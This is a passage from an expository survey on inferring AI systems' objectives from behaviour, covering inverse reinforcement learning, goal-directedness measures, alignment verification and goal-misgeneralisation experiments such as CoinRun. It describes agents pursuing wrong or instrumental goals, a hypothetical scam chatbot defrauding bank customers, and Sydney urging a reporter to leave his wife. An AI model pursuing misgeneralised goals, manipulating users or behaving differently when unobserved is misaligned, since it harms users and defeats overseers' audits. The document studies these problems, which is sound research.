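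Limiting the size of these rewards might avoid the problem. If no single reward in the example could exceed 1, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor would change the value of the longer route by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the observer then has to be sure that the true reward function is in the restricted set.

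Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent (β = 1) that prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one that prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. The two agents have opposite preferences, but an observer would need about 160,000 choices from either one for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. This result is less worrying than the one about discounting because, as they acknowledge, the proof only shows a problem for agents that are nearly indifferent to everything, and observers may be able to exclude such agents.

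### Means mistaken for ends

An observer can also misjudge why someone made a choice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In that second case, vegetables are an instrumental goal, pursued for the sake of something else, and health is the terminal goal.

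In the language of reinforcement learning, the mistake is to confuse a state's reward with its value, which includes everything the person expects to follow. Marklund and colleagues say that an inferred reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of units and zero point,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward and V is the value under the best policy. (This β has nothing to do with rationality.) One might expect a little conflation to be harmless or even useful, because it rewards the agent for making progress. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

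- In the common state the reward is 0. "Move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. "Move" leads to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps the agent in place.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves, earning an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent that always moves spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. The table compares the two policies as more value is mixed into the reward. Values are relative to the common state.

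| Reward that the agent optimises | Common | Instrumental | Terminal | Average if always moving | Average if staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 10% value | 0 | 0.78 | 19.9 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 20% value | 0 | 2.55 | 19.8 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| Value only | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 |

The agent still behaves well with 10% conflation, but above about 13% it goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. The threshold is much lower when the prize is larger and takes longer to reach. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, conflation of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to this outcome.

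Potential shaping also adds something like value to the reward, but it doesn't change which policies are optimal. An agent gains nothing from shaping by waiting in a promising state, whereas under a conflated reward it receives the added value again at every step.

Learning from human feedback can easily conflate reward and value. The standard method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of the clip. In that case, if the clips are single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states, the method returns the value function, up to a constant (the last row of the table). Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

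Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to get past a ladder to fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward for being close to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps a patient practising one-minute abstentions indefinitely, because it would get no more reward once the patient was cured.

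The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever agents can rarely return to high-reward states but can linger in promising but unrewarding ones. They concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. The harm also depends on what people's feedback reflects. In 2024, Bradley Knox and colleagues showed that the best policies stay the same if the learned reward equals an action's advantage, which is how far its value falls short of the best action's. In their experiments, however, agents trained on approximations of the advantage often did poorly.

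### When the demonstrator is a machine

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem does not require the agent to be human, and the three degenerate pairs fit a neural network as well as they fit a person. An auditor of a trained network has other evidence, though, because the engineers know the discount factor, the training reward and, if they trained the network in a simulator, the dynamics. They can also put the network in any state and read off its exact action probabilities, which removes the sampling error that made 160,000 choices necessary. This helps most with the smaller errors. But a network that has acquired its own goal may not discount the future at the rate its engineers used in training, and an assistant that works on the open internet has no known transition function.

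The auditor can also use knowledge of the training to choose an assumption about the planner. Training strengthened whatever earned reward, so the auditor might assume that the network competently pursues the training objective. That would assume the answer to the auditor's question, which is whether the network pursues that objective or something else. A weaker assumption, that the network is competent at whatever it pursues, isn't circular, but it would lead the auditor to misread the agent that never learned to jump.

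Inspecting an agent's program may identify its reward function when observing its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, although he is betting as if he had it. Alice might call because she wants his money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, a reader could check whether it calls when its estimated probability of winning is above or below one half. This check works only if the variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a neural network's internal variables are not labelled.

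The auditor also has different needs. When a machine acts on a person's behalf, the choice between explanations of that person's behavior determines what the machine should do, so mistaking a reward for its opposite would be disastrous. An auditor who only wants to predict a machine could use either (p, R) or (−p, −R), because both pairs make the same predictions in every situation. The choice matters when the auditor uses the reward without its planner, by training another system on it or comparing it with what the designers intended.

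## Arguments about being aligned with a revealed objective

An auditor who has chosen a behavioural model and inferred a reward function may report that the system "is aligned with its revealed objective". This compares the system with a description of its own behaviour, although it sounds like a finding about safety. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about people whose wishes conflict, treats alignment as a relation between two systems and discusses whether it is reflexive, meaning that a system counts as aligned with itself. The auditor's statement means little more than that. It can express any of four claims.

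1. Fit: the inferred reward function accounts for the recorded behaviour.
2. Prediction: it also predicts behaviour that the auditor did not use to infer it.
3. Match: it agrees with the intended objective.
4. Worth: the intended objective is desirable.

Suppose a chatbot persuades some bank customers to move their savings to a "safe account" that belongs to criminals. An auditor infers from 1,000 chats that the bot is maximising a reward function, the amount of money reaching that account. The auditor then uses this function to predict what the bot will do in 200 new chats, including when a customer hesitates, asks for proof or offers a smaller sum, and nearly every prediction is right. In one version of this case the criminals built the bot, and in the other a bank installed the same software, believing it was a customer-service assistant.

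| Claim | Criminals built the bot | A bank installed it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | True | True |
| Prediction | True | True |
| Match | True | False |
| Worth | False | True |

The bot behaves identically in both versions, so no recording of it could tell the auditor which column applies.

### Why every system has an objective that fits

Inverse reinforcement learning selects a reward function because it fits the agent's recorded behavior, so a good fit is not evidence that the agent is aligned, or even that it has a goal. A function that rewards whatever the agent does will fit any behavior.

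This affects a well-known argument about advanced AI. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, can lose three pennies and end up with the fruit it started with. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid these losses, so some people concluded that it would pursue a goal, and would be dangerous if that goal were slightly wrong.

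In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects to the last step. Even the agent that swaps fruit in a circle maximises a utility function, one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the agent does. The best-known coherence theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, restricts how an agent chooses between gambles. But Shah notes that in a world without chance, its axioms require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes are transitive. If each outcome is a whole history of the world, an observer can always rank the history the agent chose above the others.

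*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence at least pushes agents towards having goals. An agent that cares about outcomes to some degree does worse by its own standards whenever its choices conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflict. Reinforcement learning probably has a similar effect, since it usually rewards outcomes and selects against agents that waste effort going in circles. These are good reasons to expect goals in advanced systems generally, but an auditor cannot use them to determine whether a particular system has a goal or what that goal is.

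McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, extend the problem to beliefs. They attribute to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and they accept the attribution if the system acts optimally given both. Every system has at least one acceptable attribution. Every deterministic system also has one that makes its actual behaviour the only optimal behaviour, because the system is taken to believe that any other behaviour would leave it no chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another.

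Even in the corridor, the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as what it wants. IRL usually assumes that both the observer and the agent know the environment. If the coin is on the left and the agent goes right, it may want to reach the right-hand end, or it may want the coin and wrongly believe that the coin is on the right. McGregor and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the general point that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the agent's beliefs, and that nobody can infer those beliefs from behaviour without knowing something about what the agent values.

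### Prediction and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended, which is how someone can look at an alarm clock and know when it will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and then what it ought to want, and we expect it to act accordingly.

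Dennett rejects applying the intentional stance to a lectern because it gives no new predictive power. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose its desires to match. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win does help predict its moves. Dozens of moves may be legal, but only about half a dozen have anything to recommend them, and someone who makes this assumption can narrow the options to those without knowing anything about the computer's circuits.

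Dennett holds that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's later summary, counts any system that people can predict using the intentional stance as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so a system can have desires in Dennett's sense without having an internal objective in theirs.

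An auditor can use Dennett's test of prediction, but his rule for attributing desires, which is to attribute those the system ought to have, is harder to apply to a machine. For people, Dennett begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, but nobody has a comparable list for neural networks. An auditor who instead attributes a desire to be helpful, because the developers wanted one, has adopted the design stance and assumed that training worked. Dennett remarks that the design stance stops working for an alarm clock full of liquid helium, and it can also stop working for a trained network under distribution shift.

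### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used a calculation to choose between treating a system as a device and treating it as an agent. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. The triangle could be a device that reacts by fixed rules to its last move and to whatever is in the cell in front of it, or an agent that takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, making mistakes at some rate. Each explanation is a mixture of many specific rules or goals, and they gave the two mixtures equal prior probability.

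Each score in the table below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under an explanation. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
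| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference in scores makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". Each score is the sum of how badly the explanation predicted each move from the moves before it, so comparing scores tests prediction. For the random path, giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every move would have scored 138.6, which is better than both explanations.

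The triangle that changed balloons is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. If agents must keep a single fixed goal, the agent score rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. The list of possible goals matters just as much, because a triangle that sought a fifth object not on the list might well have been classified as a device.

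Orseau and colleagues also consider letting a device be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. One such program contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Even an endless record could therefore provide only limited evidence of agency. This argument is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity. Penalising slow programs greatly weakens the limit, but the result still depends on what the observer chooses to penalise.

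A thermostat is about as easy to describe by a rule ("heat when cold") as by a goal ("keep the room at 20 degrees"), and so is the agent that always walks right in the corridor. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe by a goal. It plays well without any search, and Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights.

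### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) places systems on a scale of goal-directedness instead of classifying each one as an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), adapts the maximum causal entropy method of IRL. IRL searches for the goal that best explains a system's behaviour, whereas MEG measures how much a given goal helps to predict that behaviour.

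1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every level of rationality β, work out the policy that gets the corresponding amount of utility and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the β whose policy best predicts the system's actual decisions, and compare it with random guessing.

In symbols, for a single decision with n options,

MEG = maximum over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)],

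where the average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts its behaviour also does so 80% of the time, with β = log 2. This policy's average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

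| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how unlikely it is that the system's performance was an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign when the system does worse than chance. Without that sign, a scam bot and a fraud blocker could get the same score for "money reaching the criminals' account".

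An agent scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence, so the agent with a strong preference about the weather would score zero for that preference. Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, which solves the earlier problem of distinguishing strong preferences from careful choices, at least for this purpose.

If nobody knows the utility function, the software can search a class of functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and examined the best policy for each version. The true reward's score fell as the goal grew, because many policies do well at an easy task. The search still produced high scores, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this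 better than the true reward did. An auditor who reported this narrower goal would have found a mismatch between the revealed objective and the true one, even though the agent was optimal for the true one.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. The scam bot can affect the criminals' bank balance only through customers' transfers, so its score for the transfers will be at least as high as its score for the balance. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But the scores don't show whether the bot's ultimate goal is the transfers or the balance, and Marklund and colleagues showed how much damage confusing means with ends can do.

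The goal-directedness score also depends on which variables the observer measures. Every deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. The score describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the environment, which may be impractical at large scale.

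In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy looks more like the solution to a randomly chosen reward function, preferably one that is zero almost everywhere, or more like a policy picked at random. In 10,000 small artificial worlds, simple classifiers learned to tell the two apart, mainly by whether the policy ends up staying in one state. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, sometimes with a training signal on every token (a word or part of a word) and sometimes on only one token per example. A classifier using the model's internal activations could tell the versions apart, even on a second set of problems. But nobody has shown that training on one token makes a model more goal-directed, so the classifier may have detected only the training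 method.

### Which objective the system should match

A high score on any of these measures supports the claim of prediction. To test the claim of match, the auditor needs a second objective for comparison. Gabriel's candidates for this second objective range from instructions to values, and they can require quite different behaviour.

Suppose the scam bot has convinced a customer that thieves are about to empty his account. He asks his bank's genuine assistant to move his savings to the "safe account". He has approved every similar transfer in the past.

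| Standard | What it asks of the assistant | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Make the transfer | Literal obedience defeats his purpose |
| Intentions | Protect his savings, so stop and warn him | Another customer may intend to defraud someone |
| Revealed preferences | Make the transfer, as he always approves them | His past choices may have harmed him |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew who owned the account | A well-informed criminal still wants to steal |
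| Interests | Keep his savings safe, perhaps even against his wishes | Someone has to decide what is good for him |
| Values | Do what is right by him and by others | People disagree about what is right |

Gabriel finds broad agreement among technical researchers that systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. Understanding an intention may require some grasp of preferences and values, for instance if the instruction is to do what is best for everyone. A person may also have no clear intention for an unforeseen situation, and the system will then need sound defaults. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the broader objection that instructions, intentions and preferences can each be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

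Gabriel thinks values are the best target for alignment. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds his definition of values too vague to put into practice. It instead defines them as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. This definition is more specific, but a record of choices will not be enough to identify the criteria. Two customers may both refuse a loan, one out of prudence and the other out of religious conviction, and a researcher would have to ask them why.

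*The self-unalignment problem* adds that a single person can provide several targets for alignment. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment, and the reporter presumably wanted to stay married. But he also wanted a gripping story, and Sydney's behaviour gave him one. The essay suggests that all of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned under some implicit definition of alignment. An auditor who chooses the target after seeing the behaviour can find one that matches the revealed objective almost as easily as they can find an objective that fits the behaviour.

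### Choice, welfare and what ought to be done

There are several objections to using the revealed preferences that IRL infers from people as the standard for alignment. *Position* (2024), a survey of work on aligning humans and AI, lists three from Gabriel: people prefer some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. For example, someone whom banks have always turned down may stop wanting a loan. Satisfying users can also harm other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points to the pursuit of "engagement" and the spread of misinformation online.

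Economists had this argument long before AI researchers did. In 1973, Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show that people's choices can differ from what would make them better off by their own preferences. Suppose two prisoners each get 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 20 years. A prisoner who cares only about getting a short sentence does better to confess, whatever the other does. If both stay silent, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each would rather serve 2 years than go free and let the other serve 20. But they may still want to go free and be staying silent because of a moral rule. Acting as if they had different preferences then gets them both a result they actually prefer, 2 years in prison instead of 10.

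Hausman's point about beliefs applies to the bank customer. He chose to put his money in the criminals' account, but only because he thought the account was safe. If we inferred his preferences from that choice alone, we would conclude that he prefers the criminals to have his savings, and that the scam bot gives its victims what they want.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalises the worry. People form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A standard based only on whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. People also have preferences at several levels, such as a wish to spend and a wish to be someone who saves, and it is unclear which should have authority.

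In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the common view that an aligned system maximises the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined preferences. They think that people are not well described as maximisers and that preferences should not be the basic standard. They propose judging a system by norms that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. A bank's assistant would then have to meet the standards for a good bank assistant, as a human clerk does. This is a more realistic standard for a chatbot than a complete account of each customer's utility, but it is even harder to write as a reward function that could be compared with the output of IRL.

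Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what everyone wanted, "most people want X" would not by itself entail that anyone ought to bring X about. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone who believes that a good life consists in getting what one wants can draw that conclusion only by adding the belief as a premise, and must then say whether the criminals' wants count too. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions help an observer work out what a person wants, but they don't establish whether to satisfy those wants, and neither would more recordings.

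### A driving test for values

If the standard is settled, an auditor may not need to infer the system's objective. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a "driver's test" that checks, with as few questions as possible, whether an agent's behaviour agrees with a person's values. They consider both people who can state their reward function and people whose values are only implicit.

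Testing an agent can be shorter than inferring its reward because the examiner knows the right answers. Suppose the person's reward in the small corridor is the staircase (0, 1, 2, 3). The examiner asks what the agent would do in each of the four cells. If it would go right from the first three and stay in the last, it passes the test for that corridor, and the examiner doesn't need to know whether the agent's reward is the staircase, "end only" or "end plus bonus".

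With a wall in the corridor, those three rewards lead to different behaviour, so a test for all environments has to check more. Amin and Singh's experimenter needed a series of gambles between the best and worst cells to locate each cell's reward, but an examiner who expects the staircase only has to confirm it. In cell 1, a staircase agent should accept the gamble at a 34% chance of the best cell and refuse it at 32%. In cell 2, it should accept at 68% and refuse at 66%. One experiment can offer both higher chances and another both lower ones, so two experiments locate both rewards to within two hundredths of the full range. An agent with the opposite reward would answer wrongly every time, though an agent that was indifferent to everything might pass by luck.

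Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of queries can verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many test environments. Their analysis of exact verification assumes a rational agent. For other cases they offer heuristic and approximate tests, which they tried in a range of grid worlds and in a simulated driving task.

The corridor example shows what such a test assumes. The examiner must know the person's values well enough to mark the answers. The agent must be rational, because otherwise a wrong answer may reflect a mistake in planning. Its reward must also depend on the things that the test varies. Questions about the five cells of the original corridor, for example, would not detect an agent whose reward depends on reaching the right-hand end and not on the coin. The agent must behave the same way after the test as during it. Finally, the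 test checks agreement with a particular person, so criminals could use it to certify their scam bot.

### Refuting and supporting a claim of alignment

A defender of revealed objectives can accept all of this and reply that these objectives are still useful evidence, especially against a claim of alignment. Such a claim implies that the system behaves in certain ways, and the record can show that it doesn't. If the bank says that its assistant serves customers, but the only plausible reward functions that fit the chats involve sending customers' money to strangers, the bank is wrong.

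Refuting a claim about an agent's objective takes fewer premises than supporting one, though it still takes some. When the coin is in cell 3 and the agent walks right from cell 4, the auditor can reject the combined claim that the agent wants the coin, knows where it is and can reach it. The auditor may not know which part is false, but for many purposes this doesn't matter, because each of the three failures is a reason not to rely on the agent to collect coins.

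It also takes much less evidence to refute the claim that the assistant never asks for a transfer to the criminals than to support it. A single chat containing such a request refutes it. If 300 randomly chosen chats contain no such request, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar chats do, since a rate of 1% would produce no requests in 300 chats only about one time in twenty. That confidence does not extend to chats with different kinds of customer. An inferred reward can help the auditor choose which customers to test. If it implies that the assistant will press harder when a customer has more money, the auditor can check by staging chats with rich customers.

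To support a claim of alignment, the auditor has to add premises to the revealed objective and defend each of them.

1. The behavioural model is close enough to the truth, including its assumptions about what the system believes, how well it plans and how much it discounts the future.
2. Every reward function that fits the record under this model leads to acceptable behaviour in the situations that matter. It is not enough that the one returned by the software does.
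3. The system will go on behaving as predicted after deployment, including in unfamiliar situations and when it has no sign that anyone is watching.
4. Someone has stated the intended objective in a form that allows a comparison, for example by STARC distance, and any remaining difference is too small to matter.
5. The intended objective is worth pursuing, by a standard that the auditor names, once everyone it affects has been taken into account.

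In a small simulated world, an auditor might establish the first two premises by knowing how the agent learned and varying its surroundings. The designers of a simple game can supply the fourth premise. The fifth premise needs an ethical argument for any system.

The list does not mention an internal objective. If the system will behave well in every situation that matters, it makes no difference to the people it deals with whether it represents a goal. But the auditor cannot observe every such situation in advance, and finding that the system represents the intended goal and uses it to choose would be one of the better reasons to believe the third premise. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggested in 2024 that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals in a way that remains valid under distribution shift, though they judged that behavioural methods were still more practical.

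## Experiments with agents trained in games and mazes

Several of these premises are easier to check in a game. The researchers know the training reward because they wrote it, and they can move the coin, make a wall passable or offer the agent a choice it has never faced.

### CoinRun

CoinRun, the video game behind the corridor example, generates a new level for each run. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which earned 10 points. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally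 ran past the coin to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation.

An agent that behaves like this could be heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using the comparison of agents and devices from the previous section. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new setting but its path is more probable for an agent with some goal than for a device. They tested the definition on simulated paths in a small grid, where lower scores mean a better fit. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it counted as goal-directed. A path that mostly wandered scored 72 as an agent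 and 69 as a device, so it counted as a failure of capability.

The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still as that share increased. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure, and fixed it by placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These agents went for the coin even in parts of the level where it had never appeared during training.

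Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score on each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average score, it may produce either a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that always goes to the corner. In the paper's mazes, standard training needed levels that distinguish the two goals to make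 up about 10% of the total in two of the three tasks, and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a different way of choosing levels. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep giving it mazes with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that an agent which comes within ε of the optimum for this kind of training also comes within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the available levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were informative. On a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimate of the attainable reward was wrong. The proof assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, so someone has to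 know what the agent should do there.

### What a success rate says about a goal

*CoinRun*, the follow-up study, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. The study compared it with a baseline that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Without that comparison, the agent's success rate might suggest that it pursues the coin but often fails to reach it.

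| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate a person picked | 71.70% |

The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that is not pursuing it will still pick it up more than half the time. The standard agent picked it up only 3.63 percentage points more often. With so many levels, this gap is much too large to be due to chance, but it is poor evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava travels further than one that moves at random, so it runs into more coins.

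A better control would have the trained agent's skills but no way to aim for the coin. Shah and colleagues created one by making the coin invisible to their original agent, which still earned almost as much reward. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

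Watching single runs also helped. In one level, the coin lay in plain view behind the standard agent while it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall. This level gave better evidence of the agent's goal than thousands of levels with the coin on its route would have.

The last two rows of the table come from ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, where some of the researchers worked. ACE took images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels. One rewarded getting the coin and the other getting to the right. A person who knew what the designers wanted then looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin.

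### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young compared many more goals than the two in CoinRun, using mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each training maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents, each on a second goal that was always red or black, which produced 96 two-stage agents in addition to the original 12. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a worthless distractor.

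Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair. Training had given the agents no reason to rank most of these objects, so they could easily have wandered or chosen inconsistently.

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess players use for ratings. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is

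P(A over B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

This is the noisy chooser of Bayesian IRL in different units, with the scores as the revealed objective. An agent sometimes reaches neither object before time runs out, so "no goal" also gets a score, which is set to zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 runs, B in 20 and neither in 20. A accounts for 75% of the runs that end in A or B, and for 75% of the runs that end in A or "no goal". B and "no goal" are equally common. The scores that fit are 191 for A and 0 for B.

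To test the scores, the researchers fitted them to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart. No set of scores could do this for an agent whose preferences were mostly cyclic, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

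Overall, shape affected these preferences more than colour did, but the balance varied with the training goal. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more for an agent trained to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so knowing the general type of network is not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow.

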